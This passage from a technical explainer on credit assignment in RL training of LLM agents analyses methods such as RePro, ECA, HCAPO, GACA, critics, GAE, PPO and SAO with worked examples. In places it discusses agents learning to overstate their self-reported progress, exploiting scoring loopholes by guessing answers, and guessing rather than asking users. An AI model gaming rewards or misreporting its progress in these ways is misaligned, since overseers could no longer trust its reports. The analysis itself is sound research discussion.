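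0.1(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) = 0.1(γpₜ₊₁ − pₜ) + 0.1(1 − γ)pₜ₊₁

The first part has the right form. The second is an extra reward of up to 0.005 per turn, with γ = 0.95, for being in a state with a high estimate. An agent could collect it by waiting just before the purchase, but even an endless wait would earn at most 0.1 in discounted reward, while a single turn of delay reduces the discounted reward for success by 0.5. The extra reward affects only the part of GiGPO that compares single actions, because the comparison of whole attempts doesn't discount rewards.

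RePro also never subtracts the final potential. The last turn earns no progress reward, so the undiscounted sum of progress rewards is 0.1(p_T − p₁) instead of −0.1p₁. Under the hindsight prompt, the agent should give a first estimate near 0 and, after a success, a last estimate near 1. If it does, a success earns about 10.1 and a failure earns between 0 and 0.1. The effect is mostly a slightly larger reward for success. At worst, training could favor a policy that succeeds one percentage point less often but ends its failures with high estimates.

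The dependence on the outcome is harder to repair. In the theorem, the agent's action at turn t cannot change Φₜ, the potential of its current state. A hindsight estimate can break this condition. Two attempts may reach the same item page, and then one buys the right shirt while the other fails. Looking back, the agent might rate that page at 0.4 in the first attempt and 0.2 in the second. Even with γ in the right place and a final potential of zero, the bonuses from that page onwards would sum to about −0.04 after the right choice and −0.02 after the wrong one, so they would favour the wrong choice.

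Forbes and colleagues propose a general fix, which is to subtract the accumulated bonus at the end of the attempt. Their proof assumes that each bonus depends only on what has happened so far, but RePro's hindsight estimates violate that assumption too.

The theorem therefore gives RePro no guarantee. Instead, the progress signal's small weight, 0.1 next to an outcome reward of 10, protects the goal. A developer who raised the weight to get more from the signal would lose that protection.

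### Robots that predict how long they need

Ghasemipour and colleagues used the same kind of reward outside text. Their policy is a vision-language model with three billion parameters that reads camera images and an instruction and controls a robot. It first learns from recorded demonstrations to do two things. It copies the demonstrator's action, and it predicts d, the number of steps left until the goal. A robot then practises by itself, and each action earns the fall in predicted steps,

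rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

If the prediction falls from 40 to 37 after a push, the reward is 3. If a block then slips and the prediction rises to 45, the reward is −8. In a simulated task where one arm inserts a peg into a socket held by the other, the prediction rose when the policy dropped the peg and fell again when it got a better grip. When the prediction is close to zero, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it.

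The researchers call this self-improvement, but the reward comes from a frozen copy of the model, saved before the practice stage, and not from the model being trained. The copy has two advantages over a language agent that reports its progress as a percentage. It receives camera images of the table, and it was trained to estimate a quantity that the researchers could count in every demonstration.

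The estimates come from the current images, so they don't depend on later actions as RePro's do. The reward still isn't pure shaping, and here it must not be. On the real robots there was no outcome reward, and pure shaping on top of nothing would make every policy equally good. The robots discount by 0.9 per step, and the split gives

dₜ − dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − 0.9dₜ₊₁) − 0.1dₜ₊₁

The expression in brackets is the shaping. The rest penalises the robot at every step in proportion to how far it still seems to be from the goal. This penalty is a minor side effect in RePro, but it is the robots' actual objective.

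With practice, real robots raised their success rate at pushing one block to another from about 62 to about 87 per cent. Their models had first learned from either 20 or 80 per cent of the available demonstrations, and the practice added episodes equal to about 3 per cent of the full set for that task. Each experiment took about 20 hours, with one person looking after three or four robots. Another test replaced the blocks with a toy banana, which appeared in none of the robot demonstrations and tends to spin when the robot pushes it in the wrong place. Success rose from about 63 to 85 per cent in eight hours.

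The results depended heavily on the reward model's pretraining. In simulation, the researchers kept the same starting policy but computed the reward with a model that had not been pretrained on images and text. With the smaller sets of demonstrations, the robots then barely improved.

In the peg task, the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers added a small reward whenever the simulator confirmed success. After too much practice, the robots' success rates fell while the policy kept optimising the predicted steps. The researchers suspect over-optimisation of the reward but did not establish the cause.

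## How can credit be computed from the agent's own probabilities?

Training can teach an agent to overstate its progress when it writes an estimate. But a language model also assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and a program can read those probabilities directly. In *teacher forcing*, the program feeds the model a fixed text, such as the correct answer to a question, and records the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. This adds little compute to training because it takes one pass through the model for the whole text, whereas writing new text takes one pass per token.

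A change in the agent's own probabilities can serve as credit for the turn that caused it. The methods differ in which text they score and what extra information they show the model.

### Does a search make the right answer more likely?

Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO) trains agents that answer questions by searching. A turn receives credit if it raises the policy's probability of the reference answer. The developer needs that answer but no labels for individual searches. IGPO measures the probability after the whole transcript, including the agent's own reasoning, so the agent can make an answer more probable by mentioning it as a guess, even if the search found nothing.

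Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, close this loophole by showing the scorer only the question and the documents retrieved so far. The scorer in their method, ECA, is a frozen copy of the policy, which they replace with the updated policy after every training step. Rewording a thought can't change the score, and rewording a query changes it only if the search returns different documents. The score of a set of documents D is

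Φ(D) = (1/L) Σ log π(yₗ | question, D, y₁ … yₗ₋₁)

where y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the reference answer and π is the frozen copy's probability. It is the average log-probability per token, so an answer doesn't score lower merely for being long.

Suppose the question asks where the architect of a certain concert hall was born, and the reference answer is Lyon, which we treat as a single token. The agent's first search finds the architect's name, and its second finds a biography. The probabilities in this example are invented.

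| Documents seen | Probability of "Lyon" | Log-probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | −3.91 | |
| After search 1 | 0.05 | −3.00 | +0.92 |
| After search 2 | 0.80 | −0.22 | +2.77 |

The first search contributed only 3 of the 78 percentage points by which the probability rose, but it gets a quarter of the total gain because it made the answer two and a half times as likely, and a logarithm measures relative increases.

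A search can also pay off later, by making the next query possible. ECA therefore credits search k with its own gain and all later ones. With a budget of H searches, the return is

Uₖ = (Φ(D_H) − Φ(Dₖ₋₁)) / 2H

The agent is allowed three searches, so the divisor is 6. The first search gets 3.69 / 6 = 0.61 and the second gets 2.77 / 6 = 0.46. In a variant, the researchers cap each gain at 2 in either direction before adding the gains up. The cap can erase real progress. If three searches change the score by +4, −3 and 0, the first search gets 1/6 under the main formula and 0 with the cap.

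ECA then compares each return with the returns from four other attempts at the same question. It subtracts their mean, divides by the larger of their standard deviation and 0.25, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and multiplies by 0.1. If the four other attempts found nothing, the two searches for Lyon add 0.2 and 0.18 to the advantages of their turns. A search that returns only documents the agent has already seen can't earn a positive bonus.

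Now suppose the agent reads the biography and still answers "Paris". If all eight attempts at the question fail, GRPO provides no training signal, while ECA reinforces the two good searches. But if one of the eight succeeds, each failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.35, and the largest possible bonus raises that only to −0.15. Training then discourages the good searches, though less than it would without the bonus. ECA therefore reinforces good searches in a failed attempt only when every attempt fails. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model, every attempt failed in 3,285 of the 8,192 groups, and ECA produced a signal in 97.8 per cent of those.

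### How much did the evidence score help?

The researchers tested ECA on 51,713 questions from seven sets. The figures are the average percentage of answers that matched exactly. RLOO is closely related to GRPO.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.19 | 37.82 |
| RLOO | 35.43 | 40.56 |
| GiGPO | 36.96 | 41.09 |
| ECA | 38.22 | 42.62 |

ECA beat GRPO by 1.03 points with the smaller model and 4.80 with the larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap widened because a stronger model gives sharper estimates of the answer's likelihood. They may be right, but part of the 4.80 probably reflects a poor GRPO run, since GRPO gained almost nothing from the larger model while RLOO gained five points. ECA beat GiGPO, the strongest of the other methods that the researchers trained themselves at 7B, by 1.53 points.

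The smaller model's gain is hard to distinguish from chance, because the results don't include repeated training runs and small changes to the method had larger effects. Crediting only the words of the query, and not the reasoning that led to it, lowered the capped variant's score from 38.05 to 35.27, below GRPO. Comparing each attempt with the whole group, including itself, lowered it to 36.01. The researchers argue that both details matter, because the model decides what to search for while reasoning. The differences could equally be noise, since runs of this kind may vary by a couple of points.

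The 3B agent repeated a query in 42 per cent of its attempts when trained with GRPO, against 25 per cent with ECA. For example, when asked where the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV is located, the GRPO agent ran the same search three times and answered "Cabo Verde". The ECA agent took that name from its first search, looked up the country and answered "central Atlantic Ocean". Fewer repeats can't explain the gain at 7B, where the ECA agent repeated queries in about 8 per cent of attempts and the GRPO agent in under 1 per cent.

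Information gain can also guide how computation is allocated. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to choose which unfinished attempts the policy should continue several times.

### Looking back from a success

Many agent tasks have no short reference answer. A household chore or a purchase ends in a state of the world, which many sequences of actions could produce. *Hindsight credit assignment*, an idea that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, asks instead how much more likely an action becomes once the outcome is known. The ratio for action a in state s is

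ρ = P(a | s, success) / P(a | s)

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals P(success | s, a) / P(success | s), so a ratio of 2 means that the action doubles the chance of success. Suppose the shopping agent picks blue 60 per cent of the time and black otherwise, and that blue leads to a successful purchase 90 per cent of the time while black never does. The overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Every successful attempt contains blue, so the ratio for blue is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. The Bayes form gives the same value, 0.9 / 0.54. The ratio for black is 0.

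*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the top of this fraction with the policy itself. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and measures the probability the policy now assigns to each action it took, averaged over the action's tokens. For the bottom of the fraction, HCAPO uses the average of these scores over all actions in the attempt instead of the action's original probability.

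With that substitution, the ratio now compares an action with its neighbours, so a routine action that was always likely can score higher than a decisive one. A hypothetical attempt with two actions shows the problem.

| Action | Probability before | Probability in hindsight | True ratio | HCAPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Decisive | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.77 |

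Tan and colleagues justify the substitution by noting that an action's original probability equals its hindsight probability averaged over all possible outcomes. However, the average they use is taken over different actions with one outcome. A safeguard sets negative corrections in successful attempts to zero, so the decisive action in the example would get neither extra credit nor a penalty.

HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the discounted final reward, standardises the product across the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage. With Qwen2.5-7B, success on ALFWorld rose from 77.6 per cent under GRPO to 91.4 per cent under HCAPO, and on WebShop from 66.1 to 73.8 per cent. The hindsight scoring took 8.3 per cent of training time. GiGPO, which uses no hindsight, reached 90.8 per cent on ALFWorld and 72.8 per cent on WebShop. Its gaps to HCAPO are smaller than the standard deviations between runs,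 which were 1.3 to 3.2 points, so the two methods are effectively tied.

The researchers warn that small models may reason too poorly for precise hindsight, but the gains over GRPO were at least as large with a 1.5B model, at 14.2 and 11.7 points. HCAPO agents also finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, which the researchers attribute to the hindsight scores pruning redundant actions. Discounting may explain some of this reduction, because it gives a larger reward to actions closer to the end and so favours short successes whatever the ratio.

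Hindsight can also give too little credit to exploration. An ALFWorld agent looking for a mug may open two empty cupboards before finding it in the fridge. A model conditioned on how the attempt ended assigns a low probability to opening the cupboards, so those actions earn less credit, even though they were reasonable given what the agent had seen.

### Comparing the agent with a better-informed copy

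HCAPO's scorer has the same weights as the agent but receives more information. Researchers call the general technique *self-distillation*. A "teacher" copy of the model receives information that the "student" lacks, and training moves the student towards the teacher's choices. The difference between their log-probabilities for a token can act as a reward for that token. *TurnOPD* (2026) notes that studies have found such dense, per-token supervision unreliable on long trajectories.

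Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, turn these token differences into credit for whole turns. Their privileged information is a *skill*, a short text about useful subgoals and patterns of action, which a keyword search retrieves from a library. The evidence from turn k is

eₖ = log π(aₖ | sₖ, skill) − log π(aₖ | sₖ)

where sₖ is the history and aₖ the agent's response. Unlike HCAPO, AgentOPSD divides by the response's own probability without the extra information. If the skill makes the response more likely, the method treats the response as a sign of coming success.

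AgentOPSD then keeps a running estimate of the probability that the attempt will succeed. It starts from the group's success rate, converts it to log-odds and adds each turn's evidence, with older evidence fading by 5 per cent per turn. A turn's credit is the change in the estimated probability. If a quarter of the attempts succeeded and we ignore the fading, evidence of +1 in the first turn raises the estimate from 0.25 to 0.48. The same evidence in a fourth turn, after three others like it, raises it only from 0.87 to 0.95. The same evidence therefore gives a turn more credit when the outcome is still uncertain.

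The method multiplies GRPO's advantage by a positive weight, which is larger for turns whose change in belief agrees with the real outcome. Because the weight is always positive, the belief affects only the size of the advantage, not whether an attempt counts as good. The method reinforces turns that raised the belief more strongly when the attempt succeeds, and penalizes turns that lowered it more strongly when the attempt fails.

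With Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, the method raised success from 81.2 per cent under GRPO to 89.1 per cent. GRPO with an ordinary self-distillation loss used the same skills but reached 80.4 per cent, so the skills alone don't explain the gain. Success fell to 82.8 per cent when the researchers used the raw evidence eₖ as credit instead of the change in belief, and to 78.9 per cent when they didn't use the group's success rate as a starting point.

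These differences are less convincing when compared with the effect of the fading rate. The agent reached 87.5 per cent with no fading, 82.0 per cent with 10 per cent fading and 85.2 per cent with 20 per cent fading. The results do not consistently rise or fall as fading increases, which suggests that chance moves them by several points. A rival method, StepOPSD, scores each step separately without a running belief and reached 88.4 per cent, so the main evidence for the belief update is the ablation.

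The evidence also depends on the quality of the skill. A keyword match can retrieve advice that doesn't fit the task, and the teacher will then favour responses that follow it.

### Probabilities without an answer

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its signal only from the probabilities that the agent assigned to its own tokens as it wrote them, so it needs neither an answer nor a skill. The method, GACA, builds on GiGPO, which combines a comparison of whole attempts with a local comparison of actions taken after the same observation. GiGPO combines the two in fixed proportions, and GACA chooses the proportions at each turn.

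Let Hₜ be the average surprise of turn t, the negative log-probability per token, and let cₜ be Hₜ divided by its mean over the attempt. The weight on the local comparison and the resulting advantage are

λₜ = min(0.5 + 0.25cₜ, 1)

Aₜ = (1 − λₜ)A_attempt + λₜA_step

A turn of average surprise has a weight of 0.75. A turn twice as surprising relies entirely on the local comparison. The researchers reasoned that surprise often marks a real choice between different actions, where a detailed comparison is worth its extra noise. They checked this on 32 ALFWorld tasks by sampling 32 new responses at each of two points in an attempt. Two responses led to different actions 17.9 per cent of the time at the more surprising point and 10.4 per cent at the other.

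Surprise is therefore used to pick out the turns that need closer examination, and the outcome rewards still determine whether those turns were good. With a 1.5B model on ALFWorld, GACA reached 96.88 per cent, compared with 93.05 for the best fixed weight and 88.54 when the weights were shuffled among the turns of each attempt. The additional computation took 0.09 seconds of a 372-second training step. However, each score comes from one trained model evaluated three times. On the same benchmark with the same model, GiGPO's standard deviation between training runs was 1.7 points in one version and 4.7 in another, so more runs are needed to confirm GACA's 3.8-point gain over the best fixed weight.

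*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) measures whether the agent uses what it finds. A frozen copy of the policy computes the probability of the agent's next action twice, once with the latest search results visible and once with them hidden. If the results make the action more likely, the turn receives credit. This detects an agent that ignores its searches and answers from memory. The method doesn't distinguish good evidence from bad, because a misleading page may influence the next action as much as a helpful one.

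### Statements checked against later evidence

Research on self-generated credit also includes ReBel and Self-Credit. Both have the agent make a statement and then check it against something the agent doesn't control, rather than using the agent's probabilities.

In ReBel, which Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, introduced, the agent lists what it believes about the world before each action, as a set of true-or-false facts. It might claim that the key is in the box. When the agent opens the box, a program compares the claim with what the environment shows. The reward for the turn is

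r = (claims the observation supports) / (claims the observation can test)

The program holds back claims that cannot yet be tested until later evidence settles them. ReBel also compares actions from different attempts when the agent held the same beliefs, whereas GiGPO requires the same observation.

The claims describe the state of the world, not progress, so an agent could describe a kitchen correctly while achieving nothing in it. The ablation suggests that the reward for accurate beliefs is a minor part of the method. On ALFWorld with a 1.5B model, GRPO reached 60.9 per cent after a supervised warm-up. Asking the agent to write down its beliefs raised this to 78.1, then grouping turns by belief raised it to 93.0, and also rewarding accurate beliefs raised it to 96.9. Over three runs the full method averaged 93.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.1, so the 3.9-point gain from the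 reward could be due to chance.

Like RePro, *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's judgement in hindsight. It trains research agents whose histories outgrow the model's context. When the history gets too long, the agent writes a summary to continue from and cites the few turns it considers decisive. It cites turns again at the end. The method then looks for similar turns in other attempts at the same question. For example, two searches match if they returned largely the same documents.

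How much each citation counts depends on real outcomes. In a successful attempt, a cited turn's advantage is normally multiplied by 1.5. The multiplier rises to 2.5 if at least two successes and no failures cite a matching turn, and drops to 1 if a failure also cites one. In a failed attempt, a turn cited by at least two failures and no successes initially gets 1.5 times the blame, and this penalty fades during training.

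On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions over a fixed collection of documents, Self-Credit scored 47.0 per cent with Qwen3-32B and 40.6 per cent with Qwen3-8B. SUPO, which also summarises its history but gives every turn equal credit, scored 36.9 and 32.1 per cent. The test set has only 83 questions, so the gains are about eight questions with the 32B model and seven with the 8B model.

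The ablation shows how much the citations owe to the check.

| Version | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Credit | 47.0 | 40.6 |
| Agent's citations, no comparison across attempts | 41.0 | 28.9 |
| Random citations, with the comparison | 38.6 | 32.5 |

The smaller model's own citations, when unchecked, were less useful than random citations that the method checked against outcomes. The larger model's citations depended less on this check. Both models did best when the method checked their own citations against outcomes.

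### What the probabilities miss

Much of this work starts from the complaint that GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails. Most of the methods share that weakness.

| Method | What it needs in training, besides outcomes | Signal when every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| ECA | The reference answer | Yes, if the attempts found different evidence |
| HCAPO | The successful final state | None, because it multiplies a reward of 0 |
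| AgentOPSD | A library of skills | None, because it multiplies an advantage of 0 |
| GACA | Nothing | None, apart from penalties for invalid actions |
| ReBel | A program that checks beliefs | Yes, if some beliefs were more accurate |
| Self-Credit | A way to match turns across attempts | None, because it multiplies an advantage of 0 |

Even ECA can assign no gain to a useful step if that step doesn't immediately raise the probability of the correct answer. Suppose the first search again finds the architect's name, but the model has no information about that person. The probability of "Lyon" stays at 0.02 and the gain is zero, although the second search would be impossible without the name. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation. The first search still gets its full return of 0.61 if the second succeeds, because the formula measures progress from before the first search to the end,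 but it gets nothing if the agent never makes the second search.

The same formula can also give too much credit to a search that didn't help. If the first search had found new but irrelevant pages, and the second had then found the biography without relying on them, the first would still get 0.61, because ECA blocks positive credit only for searches that return nothing new. As with GRPO, training must compare many attempts to identify which first searches tend to lead to good second ones.

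Confidence in a wrong answer causes a different error, in which a useful search gets too little credit because the agent discounts what it found. An agent that is sure the architect was born in Paris may barely change its probabilities after reading a page that says Lyon. If the probability of "Lyon" rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the search receives a credit of 0.69, a quarter of what the biography received in the first example, although both provided the same fact.

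Misplaced confidence is harder to detect without a reference answer. If the shopping agent picks black, the local comparison would show how much better other attempts did by choosing blue on the same page. But if the agent picks black without hesitation, its response contains little surprise, and GACA gives that comparison a weight closer to 0.5 than to 1. The weight decreases as the agent becomes more certain of its mistake.

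## What does a learned critic add?

A learned critic predicts the final reward, and training corrects its predictions using the actual reward from each finished attempt. Training never compares the policy's own probabilities with how often the task succeeds, so credit computed from them can reflect the policy's misplaced confidence.

### Learning from finished attempts

A critic usually starts as a copy of the policy, with a new output layer that produces a single number instead of a token. After each attempt, training reduces the squared error

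(V(sₜ) − R)²

averaged over the points in the attempt, where V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction at point t and R is the final reward. The average outcome minimises a squared error, so with rewards of 1 and 0 the critic learns a probability of success. If six in ten attempts that reach a certain item page end in the right purchase, the best prediction for that page is 0.6.

An agent rarely reaches the same page twice, but a learned critic can generalise from similar pages, including those in other tasks. Even when all four attempts to buy the blue shirt fail and GRPO provides no training signal, a critic trained on other shopping tasks can lower its prediction when the agent clicks on black.

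### From predictions to advantages

The change in the critic's prediction over one turn, plus any reward received, is the *temporal-difference error*:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The reward rₜ is zero until the last turn, and the critic's prediction after the last turn is zero by definition. The formula adds the ordinary reward to a shaping bonus that uses the critic's prediction as the potential. The discount γ is usually 1 when developers train language models on human feedback, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

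*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds up the errors from turn t onwards and gives later ones less weight:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The developer chooses λ between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to the wrong-colour attempt, with γ = 1 and the earlier success estimates as the critic's predictions.

| Turn | Prediction before and after | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
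|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.3, 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.12 | −0.30 |
| Open item | 0.5, 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.16 | −0.50 |
| Choose black | 0.6, 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.53 | −0.60 |
| Choose size | 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Buy | 0.1, 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

At λ = 0, each turn is credited only with its own change in the critic's prediction. At λ = 1, the changes from that turn onward add up to R − V(sₜ), the final reward minus the critic's prediction before the turn. The good search is then penalized for the later mistake too, and only averaging over many attempts corrects that. The choice of size is penalized only slightly, because the critic already predicted failure by then, whereas GRPO gave all five turns the same advantage of −0.58.

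A low λ reduces this noise but relies more on the critic. Suppose the critic misses the mistake and predicts 0.7 after the click on black. At λ = 0, the click's advantage is +0.1 and the purchase's is −0.7. At λ = 1, the click's advantage is still −0.6, because it depends on the real outcome and the prediction before the click. At λ = 0.5, it is about −0.08, which has the right sign but is a weak signal.

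Most critics make a prediction at every token, so long attempts need a λ very close to 1. At λ = 0.95, an error 200 tokens later has a weight of about 0.00004. Some recent methods set λ = 1 − 1/(1.5l), where l is the attempt's length in tokens, so the last error has a weight of about e^(−2/3), or 0.51, at the first token, however long the attempt is.

PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues published in 2017, uses these advantages to update the policy. If ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises

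min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

With ε = 0.2, making an action with a positive advantage more likely stops increasing the objective once the action is 1.2 times as likely as it was before the update. GRPO kept this limit but dropped the critic.

### Why developers dropped the critic

Early systems that trained language models on human feedback commonly used PPO with a critic. From 2024, GRPO and similar methods displaced PPO in much of the work on reasoning. They save memory and computation by not using a critic, which is a second large network, and it is easy to sample several answers to a mathematics problem and compare them.

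The critics' predictions were also poor. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) tested value networks on mathematical reasoning and found that they barely beat chance when ranking alternative next steps. VinePPO replaces the network with sampling. It generates several continuations from each of several intermediate points in a solution and uses their average reward as that point's value. This outperformed ordinary PPO, which suggests that assigning credit to individual steps was useful and that the networks had estimated that credit badly.

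Sampling several continuations from each intermediate point is hard to do with agents. A program can resume a half-written proof from its text, but resuming a half-finished software repair also requires restoring the files and running processes. Sampling nine continuations from each turn of an 84-turn attempt would add 756 partial attempts.

### Why long tasks brought it back

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, used PPO with a critic to train GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, on long agent tasks. It had used GRPO for earlier GLM models. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news report on the release, Z.ai switched because the tasks ran so long that it had to divide attempts into pieces, which were hard to average as a group.

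The division comes from *context compaction*. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. When the agent's context is nearly full, the policy writes a summary, then continues from it and, normally, the last two turns. One attempt at a task may therefore consist of three long stretches of work and two summaries, while another needs no summary.

Group comparison is still possible in this setting. SUPO, for instance, computes one advantage for the whole attempt and assigns it to every piece, so a careful summary in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the mistake that followed it. A critic can give each piece its own value, based on the context the policy had at that point.

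GRPO also can't use a finished attempt until the slowest one in its group ends. In *asynchronous* training, the policy keeps updating while agents are still working, so by then much of the data comes from an older version of the policy. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAO, which makes one attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it finishes. Z.ai used SAO for GLM-5.2 as well.

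SAO has no group from which to compute a baseline, so it relies on the critic. It pretrains the critic before the policy starts learning, then updates it twice for every policy update so that the critic keeps up with the policy. It freezes the critic's attention layers, which had been the main source of unstable updates. GAE skips the text of the environment's replies and links the last token of one action to the first token of the next. A surprising reply still affects the advantage, because the critic's next prediction takes the reply into account.

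SAO also filters out stale data. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the agent wrote it, and leaves the token out of the update if the ratio falls outside a set range. In the mathematics experiments, the range was 0.7 to 6.

### How much did SAO's critic contribute?

The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

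| Training method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| One attempt per task, average of recent rewards as baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| GRPO with SAO's filter | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO, one critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO, all of the critic's weights trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |

Replacing the critic with an average of the last eight rewards for the same problem removed nearly all the benefit of training. Training with a single attempt per task therefore seems to need a good critic, although the comparison doesn't show whether the critic helped by providing a better baseline or by assigning credit to individual tokens.

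SAO's advantage over GRPO is much smaller. On AIME 2025 it is 3.8 points, or about one of the 30 problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate model scored 23.0 per cent before training, 27.0 after GRPO with the filter and 29.8 after SAO. In the mathematics experiments, SAO led GRPO only after about 400 training steps, so a shorter comparison would have missed the difference.

The filter probably accounts for most of the stability. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, but GRPO with the filter did not. VAPO, an earlier method with a critic but without this filter, collapsed after about 90 steps.

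Hou and colleagues also tested SAO with a goal that changed during training. A language-model judge rewarded one writing style, then a second, then a third. After each switch, SAO recovered faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards from before the switch. Fast recovery is useful for an agent that learns from users and gets only one attempt at each request, but the test used a simulated style preference, not a long task.

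### Passing credit across a summary

When training handles the pieces of a compacted attempt separately, it places the final reward at the end of each piece. The outcome then looks closer to the early work than it was. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each advantage by

(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of tokens the policy wrote in later pieces. The reward then has the discount it would have had in one unbroken attempt.

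The researchers acknowledge that the correction is approximate. It also shrinks the prediction errors within the piece and leaves out the critic's prediction at the start of the next piece. If a summary omits the path of an important file, the critic may well lower its prediction when the agent resumes without it. The summary's advantage doesn't include that drop, so the summary is penalized only if the attempt fails.

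GLM-4.5-Air, an older Z.ai model, scored 59.8 per cent on a sample of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified before training, 61.8 after training with SUPO and 66.4 after training with CompactionRL. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, CompactionRL raised its score from 21.3 to 26.2 per cent, while SUPO left it unchanged. Without the correction for later pieces, CompactionRL reached 63.0 per cent on the SWE-bench sample and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench.

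The critic doesn't explain all of CompactionRL's lead over SUPO. When tokens no longer had equal weight in the loss, CompactionRL fell to 60.0 and 21.3 per cent, no better than SUPO, even though it still used a critic. The repeated measurements are three evaluations of each model, not three training runs.

Z.ai again used single-rollout optimization and training on compacted pieces for GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and SiliconANGLE also names SAO as part of the training software. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training. But Z.ai also used more varied training environments, so the gains don't show how much the critic helped.

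### One value per turn

In an 84-turn attempt with 500 tokens per turn, a token-level critic makes 42,000 predictions, many of them mid-sentence, while a turn-level critic makes 84. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) introduced turn-level critics for language agents. Its critic learns the value of whole messages, partly from stored older attempts, and the critic's score for a message is the reward used to train the tokens within it. *Turn-PPO* (2025) applies PPO and GAE with each turn as a single action, and reports gains on WebShop and Sokoban.

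Hou and colleagues found the opposite. After 400 steps, their token-level critic scored 89.8 per cent on AIME 2025, while two turn-level versions scored 87.3 and 85.8. They argue that token-level training captures the logic of long reasoning more precisely. That may be true for mathematics, where one turn can contain pages of argument, but less true for a shopping agent whose turn is a sentence and a click.

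SAO's definition of a turn's value may also have put its turn-level versions at a disadvantage. The better version took the critic's prediction at the *last* token of a turn, after the policy had chosen its action, and subtracted it from the prediction at the end of the next turn. In the wrong-colour attempt, the prediction is 0.6 at the end of the turn that opens the item and 0.1 at the end of the turn that picks black. The drop of 0.5 therefore counts against opening the item, and the click on black gets zero. ArCHer's critic avoids this by comparing the value of a message with the value of the conversation before it. So SAO's result is weak evidence against turn-level critics in general.

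### Showing the critic the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use privileged information that the agent lacks. In *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the agent works with a simulated person on a program or a web page and has to ask about details the person left out, while the critic gets the reference solution.

Extra information in the baseline doesn't bias the policy's update. If b is any number fixed before the agent acts, its average contribution to the update is

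b Σₐ π(a | s)∇log π(a | s) = b ∇Σₐ π(a | s) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The reference solution exists before the agent acts, so b may depend on it. RePro's hindsight estimates don't have this protection, since they depend on what the agent did next.

Unlike the usual critic, SWEET-RL learns advantages directly. It scores a turn by computing the log-ratio of the probabilities that a trained model and a frozen one assign to each token, then averaging over the turn. Both models are given the reference solution. Training pushes the total score of the better of two attempts above that of the worse one. The method then samples several responses at each turn, ranks them by score and trains the policy to prefer the higher-ranked ones. It improved success and win rates by about six percentage points over other multi-turn methods.

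A critic that sees the hidden answer can also reward lucky guesses. If the customer never mentioned a colour and the agent correctly guesses blue, a critic that has the order will raise its prediction. A wrong guess on another task lowers it, so the credit averages out over enough varied tasks. But if most training customers want blue, the agent learns to guess instead of asking. An outcome reward would teach the same habit more slowly.

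### Dividing the final reward

*SPA-RL* (2025) trains a small *progress estimator* that gives each step a contribution cₜ, and penalises the squared difference between the sum of these contributions and the final reward:

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T − R)²

The contributions then serve as rewards during PPO training, together with a reward for actions that the environment can execute.

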